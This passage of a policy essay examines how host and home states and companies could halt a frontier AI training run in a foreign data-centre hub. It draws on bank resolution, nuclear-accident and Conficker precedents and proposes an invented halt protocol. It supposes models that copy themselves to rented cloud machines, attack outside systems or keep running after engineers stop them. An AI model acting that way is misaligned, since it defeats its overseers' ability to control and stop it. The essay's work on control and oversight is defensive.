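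In the hub, the run would most likely stop and the two firms would argue about money. The partner could claim its lost fees and ask a court in H to order the service resumed, as Nayara did in India. If the company had good evidence of danger, it could ask H's government to order the halt, and such an order should protect it from much of the partner's claim. The company could seek damages if the partner had obstructed the halt.

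The outcome would be much worse if the partner's technicians held the administrator's password and a recent checkpoint. They could lock the company out and restart the run themselves. The company would then need H's police to get into the building, and H's government might prefer to believe the local firm.

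## Crisis protocols agreed in advance

G, H and the company could avoid much of this conflict by agreeing, before the cluster starts, on who may order a halt, who carries it out and how the run resumes. No hosting agreement or AI accord published up to December 2026 appears to contain such a crisis protocol, though some governments may have confidential arrangements. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg names the two bodies that would have to talk to each other, but doesn't specify what they should do about a dangerous computation. No hub operates under the Saudi draft yet, so negotiators could still write a protocol into its treaties.

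### The accords and proposals of 2026

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Perez finds nothing in it about halting a system. An outside auditor might be the first to warn that a run in a foreign hub had become dangerous, but the accord does not designate anyone for the auditor to contact.

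The United States and China have agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, which they announced in nearly identical statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Days earlier, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described the original idea as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

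The direct alert channel that the U.S. and China are developing would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models. In remarks released on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Six days later, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to the same outlet's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

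Even a working hotline between Washington and Beijing would leave out the host country. If an American company's model in a Saudi hub attacked Chinese networks, Washington could warn Beijing, and Beijing could ask for a halt. Officials in Riyadh, who control the electricity, would have to hear about it from one of the other two governments. Before approving a hub, a host country could ask to join the hotline or to have its own.

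The AI companies' proposals are about how fast to develop models. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. In September, Amodei proposed evaluators who would work inside the laboratories with employee-level access and a right to publish. Amodei also proposed coordinated capability checkpoints, here meaning levels of ability that no laboratory would pass until it had met agreed conditions. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day. As Perez points out, the plan leaves open who may stop a system already running. The embedded evaluators could still be useful in a zone by giving G and H a source of information other than the company's management.

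### Binding plans and emergency orders

Perez makes the most detailed proposal for halting AI systems. Every party that controls a point where a system could be stopped would have to maintain the means to stop it there and use them on a valid order. Because no single party controls all those points, the parties would also have to adopt a binding joint interruption plan before deployment. Chinese rules on human-like AI services and Microsoft's internal standard already provide for emergency or recovery plans, but each plan covers only one firm's system.

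The EU AI Act requires a provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the act, but it doesn't require the agreement to cover the firms' duties to one another during a halt. A developer and an operator in a data zone will have a written contract anyway, so they could easily add those duties.

Perez would also let the agency that oversees an AI system give emergency orders to the companies behind it, including firms that rent out computing, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency could use this power only where necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to:

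- identify the activity to stop and limit the disruption to other users;
- give reasons;
- expire after a short period set by law, unless the agency shows again that it is necessary;
- state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them.

The companies affected could ask for a prompt review.

A stop command needs one check that it comes from the person named on it and another that this person has the authority to give it. Perez warns that if a system obeys anyone who sounds plausible, hijacking it is as easy as halting it. The model must not control either check, so that it cannot decide for itself whether an order applies to it.

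Perez's proposal would need two changes to suit a training run in a foreign hub. First, the plan would have to be due earlier. Perez is concerned with agents in use, so the proposal requires a plan before deployment, when the training run is already over. H could instead require one before approving the hub, or before any run above a certain size. Second, the proposal would have to address jurisdiction, because Perez's agency acts under one country's law, and an order from G's agency would not automatically bind an operator in H.

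Perez notes that a single agency with power over every site would have to keep channels open to all of them, direct the order of the steps and check each result. G and H cannot merge their agencies, so they would have to rely on a written sequence for much of that coordination.

### What a government must be able to do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from defence and disaster planning. Planners imagine a wide range of crises and work out what a government would have to be able to do in each, rather than ranking dangers by likelihood. In one example, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud machines, and the planners ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need.

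The team listed 65 capabilities and rated 13 of them in a pilot. Some scenarios involving loss of control required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, so one gap could make the whole response fail. All but one of the 13 mostly needed preparation before the crisis. The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two for each capability, and call the numbers illustrative. Still, the result points to a danger in a data zone, where G and H would each have only some of the necessary capabilities. G might have the experts and the power over the company's managers, while H might have the police and the breakers. Each could believe it was prepared while depending on something the other had never arranged.

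In the pilot, mobilising institutions helped in almost every scenario but was decisive in only 4 per cent, while containing a deployed model was decisive in 32 per cent. A list of telephone numbers is therefore useful, but it can't replace someone able to stop the machines.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, which takes little effort, and checking which contacts with laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators would work. They note that computing is easier to cut off where the computers are, which is a reason to let H lead on the physical steps. Their scenarios come only from published sources, so G and H could plan from the same set without sharing secrets. Their method does not specify what should trigger a response.

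### When continuity plans get in the way

The Tony Blair Institute and the World Economic Forum also want governments to prepare for crises in digital embassies, but their aim is to keep services running. The institute advises guest states to decide in advance which conditions would activate a backup abroad and who may activate it. It also lists functions that a guest state should never hand to a host or provider: control of encryption keys, identities and access; the ability to audit; and the core rules for making decisions.

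Under the Forum's framework, operators should keep tested playbooks for energy, network, cyber and supply-chain disruptions, with instructions for escalating a problem. They should also practise switching to backup systems and moving work elsewhere. Independent auditors would check the arrangement, and a joint commission could regularly review monitoring data, audit results and important changes. The Forum warns that protections that are strong on paper can fail if monitoring is weak.

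Much of this would also help with a halt, but a good continuity plan could undo one. If H cut the cluster's power, a system designed to survive power failures might resume training at another site from the latest checkpoint. The protocol therefore has to disable automatic failover for any job under a halt order, while leaving it on for G's tax records or a hospital's software.

The institute's list of functions is also written for a guest state that runs its own systems. In the invented case the company holds the keys, so G would need a law or contract that gives it some control over them. H would have no control over the keys, and could neither inspect the model nor stop the job in software. The Forum supports encryption in which intermediaries hold no keys, which has the same effect. Excluding the host in this way is reasonable for a population register, but a host that accepts a frontier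 training run could fairly ask for something in return, such as regular reports from an independent evaluator.

A protocol would help with another problem the institute raises. When a digital system hosted abroad fails, it may be hard to tell a technical fault from a political act. If H had to announce every halt on an agreed channel, G would at least know that a sudden loss of power was deliberate and what reason H gave.

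### Bank failures and stays that work abroad

Bank regulators have already had to make a halt ordered in one country take effect in another. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, many of its trading partners terminated their derivatives contracts at once, which added to the losses. Governments responded by giving regulators the power to impose a stay, a brief suspension of the right to terminate, while they move a failing bank's business to a safer owner. The stay lasts until 5 p.m. on the next business day in the United States and until midnight at the end of that day in the EU.

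Large banks often trade under English or New York law, and a New York court might not have enforced a stay ordered by a German regulator. In November 2014, eighteen of the largest banks therefore signed a protocol drafted by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). Each agreed to respect stays ordered by the others' home regulators under the regimes the protocol covered, even where another country's law governed the contract. A court would then only have to enforce the contract, without deciding whether to recognise a foreign regulator's order.

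Investment funds had less reason to give up their termination rights, so regulators required the largest banks to put similar terms into their contracts. A fund that wanted to trade with those banks had to accept those terms.

G and H could do the same in a data zone. H would approve a hub only if the developer, the operator, the building's owner and the technicians' employer all signed the same halting clause. An order from either state's named office would then count as a valid instruction under every contract, and nobody who obeyed it could be sued for breach. G would no longer need to persuade a Saudi court that its interim order was "final and executable".

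The comparison is limited because a bank stay prevents people from using a legal right, while a halt usually requires someone to act. A party that refuses might owe damages months later, but that would do little to help while the run continues. The ISDA protocol is also largely untested. When Credit Suisse, one of the eighteen signatories, came close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take it over, and regulators did not need a stay.

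### Nuclear accidents and the duty to warn

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing for two days, until radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, a state must notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

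Several of the convention's rules would suit a data zone. The duty to notify arises when a harmful release is likely, so a government can't wait until the damage is certain. The notice must include the time and place of the accident, its probable cause and how it may develop. Each state must name a contact point available at all times, and the agency organises exercises to test the system.

The duty to warn covers accidents at a state's own facilities and at those of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. In a data zone, both G and H could have this duty, and each might leave the warning to the other. A treaty for the zone should require both to give it.

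The convention does not let other states order a reactor shut down, and an AI agreement modelled on it would only spread the news faster. Detection would also be harder. Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl, but no instrument in a neighbouring country would detect that someone had copied a model's weights, so the company would have to report the theft to G and H before either could warn anyone else.

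### The Conficker group

The Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Every day the infected machines generated a list of internet addresses and checked them for instructions. A group of volunteers tried to register or block the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. Early versions generated 250 addresses a day. By April 2009 a new version was generating 50,000 a day, under more than a hundred top-level domains, such as .com and national domains.

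Perez describes the group as a mix of antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers, convened by the body that coordinates internet names. It had no power over its members. One participant recalled that it "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit".

The group largely kept the worm's creators from commanding the infected machines, but did not disinfect all of them. Its members shared an interest in success, and blocking an address took each of them little effort. A developer told to stop a nine-month run has far more to lose, so a halt inside the hub shouldn't depend on goodwill. Voluntary cooperation is more promising for copies that have left the zone, because finding them would require help from cloud companies and security firms in many countries that have no treaty with either G or H.

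### A protocol for the invented case

G, H, the developer and the operator would sign the protocol before the first large run. The version below is invented, like the case, and its time limits are illustrative.

Some events would trigger an immediate halt: the cluster attacks outside systems, someone copies the weights without permission, or the job continues after an engineer has ended it. Other triggers require judgement, such as when tests on a recent checkpoint suggest that the model has passed an agreed level of ability. The company would have a few hours to respond to these. Either state, as well as the company, could decide whether the threshold has been reached, because Perez criticises existing laws for often leaving that decision to the regulated company.

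Each state names one office that is staffed day and night, and the company names an executive and a deputy. Either office or the executive can order a 24-hour halt, but extending it requires the agreement of both states. If they disagree, a panel of experts they chose in advance must decide before the 24 hours run out whether the danger is real. If the panel decides against H, H could still refuse to restore power, but it would be breaking the treaty and would have to plead necessity.

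**Order of steps.** In most emergencies the parties would proceed as follows:

1. The officer sends the order to the engineers and, at the same moment, to the other two deciders.
2. The engineers switch off automatic restarts, save a checkpoint and end the job.
3. If they don't confirm within 15 minutes, or the link to them has failed, the shift on site does the same from a local console.
4. If the job is still running after 30 minutes, the operator cuts power to the chips but leaves the cooling, storage and logs on.
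5. If the operator refuses, H's grid controllers reduce the supply and its officials shut off the generators. G has already consented to their entry in the treaty.

During a theft or an attack on outsiders, the operator would first cut the outside network links, except for one supervised line to the remote engineers.

Every shift needs someone on site who can stop the training run without help from abroad. The password for doing so can be kept in a safe that takes two people to open. Both states would promise not to punish anyone for obeying a properly issued halt order. Otherwise, a technician might reasonably refuse to act until a lawyer confirmed which country's law applied.

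**Weights and logs.** The cluster would continuously copy its logs to a store that the model cannot change, since Perez recommends keeping essential records beyond an agent's reach. The company would encrypt its checkpoints, and during a halt G and H would each hold part of the key. Neither could read or restart the model alone. Splitting the key works only if the company has declared every copy of the checkpoints.

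Perez notes that the EU AI Act does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. To confirm a halt in the hub, an evaluator who works for neither the company nor the state that gave the order would inspect the job queue, the restart settings and the list of checkpoints. H's utility would supply the meter readings. The evaluator would report to both states within six hours and say what remained unknown, especially about copies elsewhere.

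The halt order would state what the company must show before it restarts the run, and it would lapse after 24 hours unless the deciders extended it. After a long halt, the run could resume in stages. The company would first run more tests on the checkpoint, then train briefly under supervision, then return to full operation. Access to Anthropic's two withdrawn models also came back in stages, which ended on 1 July.

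The parties would hold drills twice a year, at least one of them at night with the outside links down. Clusters often stop for faults and maintenance, so a drill could use one of those stoppages. Some drills should include a forged order, to see whether anyone obeys it.

### False alarms

Letting any one of three people stop the run will produce some mistaken halts. Suppose the cluster has 300,000 chips and each idle chip costs $3 an hour. A halt of 24 hours costs

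300,000 × 24 × $3 = $21.6 million.

A short halt that would prevent $1 billion of damage is worth ordering if the probability of that damage is above about 2 per cent. A week-long halt costs $151.2 million, so the probability would have to be above 15 per cent. This calculation assumes that the halt would prevent the damage, and nobody will know the probabilities precisely, but it supports making a short halt easy to order and a long one harder.

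Frequent false alarms may also make staff hesitate to stop the run at the next alarm. The panel should therefore review each halt afterwards and adjust the triggers. A company that objects could ask for an earlier review, but the order should stay in force meanwhile, as it would under H.R. 9917.

### Seizing a rival's computing

A host might declare an emergency to get the chips, delay a foreign competitor or gain an advantage in a trade dispute. The Tony Blair Institute lists economic coercion among the situations that governments should rehearse. G could also abuse the protocol by halting one company's run to help another.

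The rules can make inventing an emergency less rewarding. The chips would stay idle during a halt, so H could not run its own work on them. Officials could remove drives only with a representative of G present, and neither state could order a second halt on the same facts. If the panel found that a state had invented the emergency, that state would pay for the lost time. The World Economic Forum suggests time-limited protections against a host whose own demand for computing suddenly rises, and keeping halted chips idle would serve a similar purpose.

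A government ready to break the treaty openly could seize the cluster with or without these rules. They are more useful against a government that wants to appear to act lawfully, because it would have to state its reasons within hours and let outsiders test them.

### Forged stop commands

A criminal or a hostile state could try to stop the run with a false order. AI can imitate an official's voice, so a telephone call alone should never be enough. Each order could carry a digital signature, made with a key that never leaves a secure device, and a number that works only once. Before acting, the recipient would call back the office that issued the order on a separate line. A delay of a few minutes is acceptable for most training runs. During an attack, staff could disconnect the network while they checked the order.

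Restart commands should need signatures from both states, even though one decider can order a halt, because a forged restart could bring a dangerous model back, while a forged halt would lose the company some hours of work. If the channel fails, the shift on site should be allowed to stop the job on its own judgement, since waiting for a valid signature could be worse than losing a day's computing.

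### What investors would accept

A company that borrows billions of dollars for a cluster must convince lenders that the cluster will keep running. Lenders could price the risk of a 24-hour halt with known restart conditions more easily than the risk of an unlimited power that nobody has explained. Although any right to stop the machines might seem like a reason to build elsewhere, the Saudi draft already contains a broad national security clause and reserves other powers without saying how officials would use them.

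The operator's contracts with its customers would have to excuse stoppages under the protocol, or the operator would owe them compensation for obeying the law. Services that people depend on should have separate machines and power circuits, so that halting the training run doesn't stop a hospital's records system. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments.

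Investors would have a stronger objection to a halt that both states extended for months, because the company might miss its payments despite having done nothing wrong. G and H could promise compensation, but then each would have a financial reason to end the halt early. An insurance fund paid for by all the hubs would weaken that incentive, though insurers may find it hard to set a premium for an event that has never happened.

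Competition between hosts may be harder to deal with. If H requires a protocol and its neighbour does not, the company may build in the neighbour's territory instead. G could remove that incentive by requiring a protocol wherever its companies train large models abroad, and a state that licenses exports of advanced chips could require the same of buyers.
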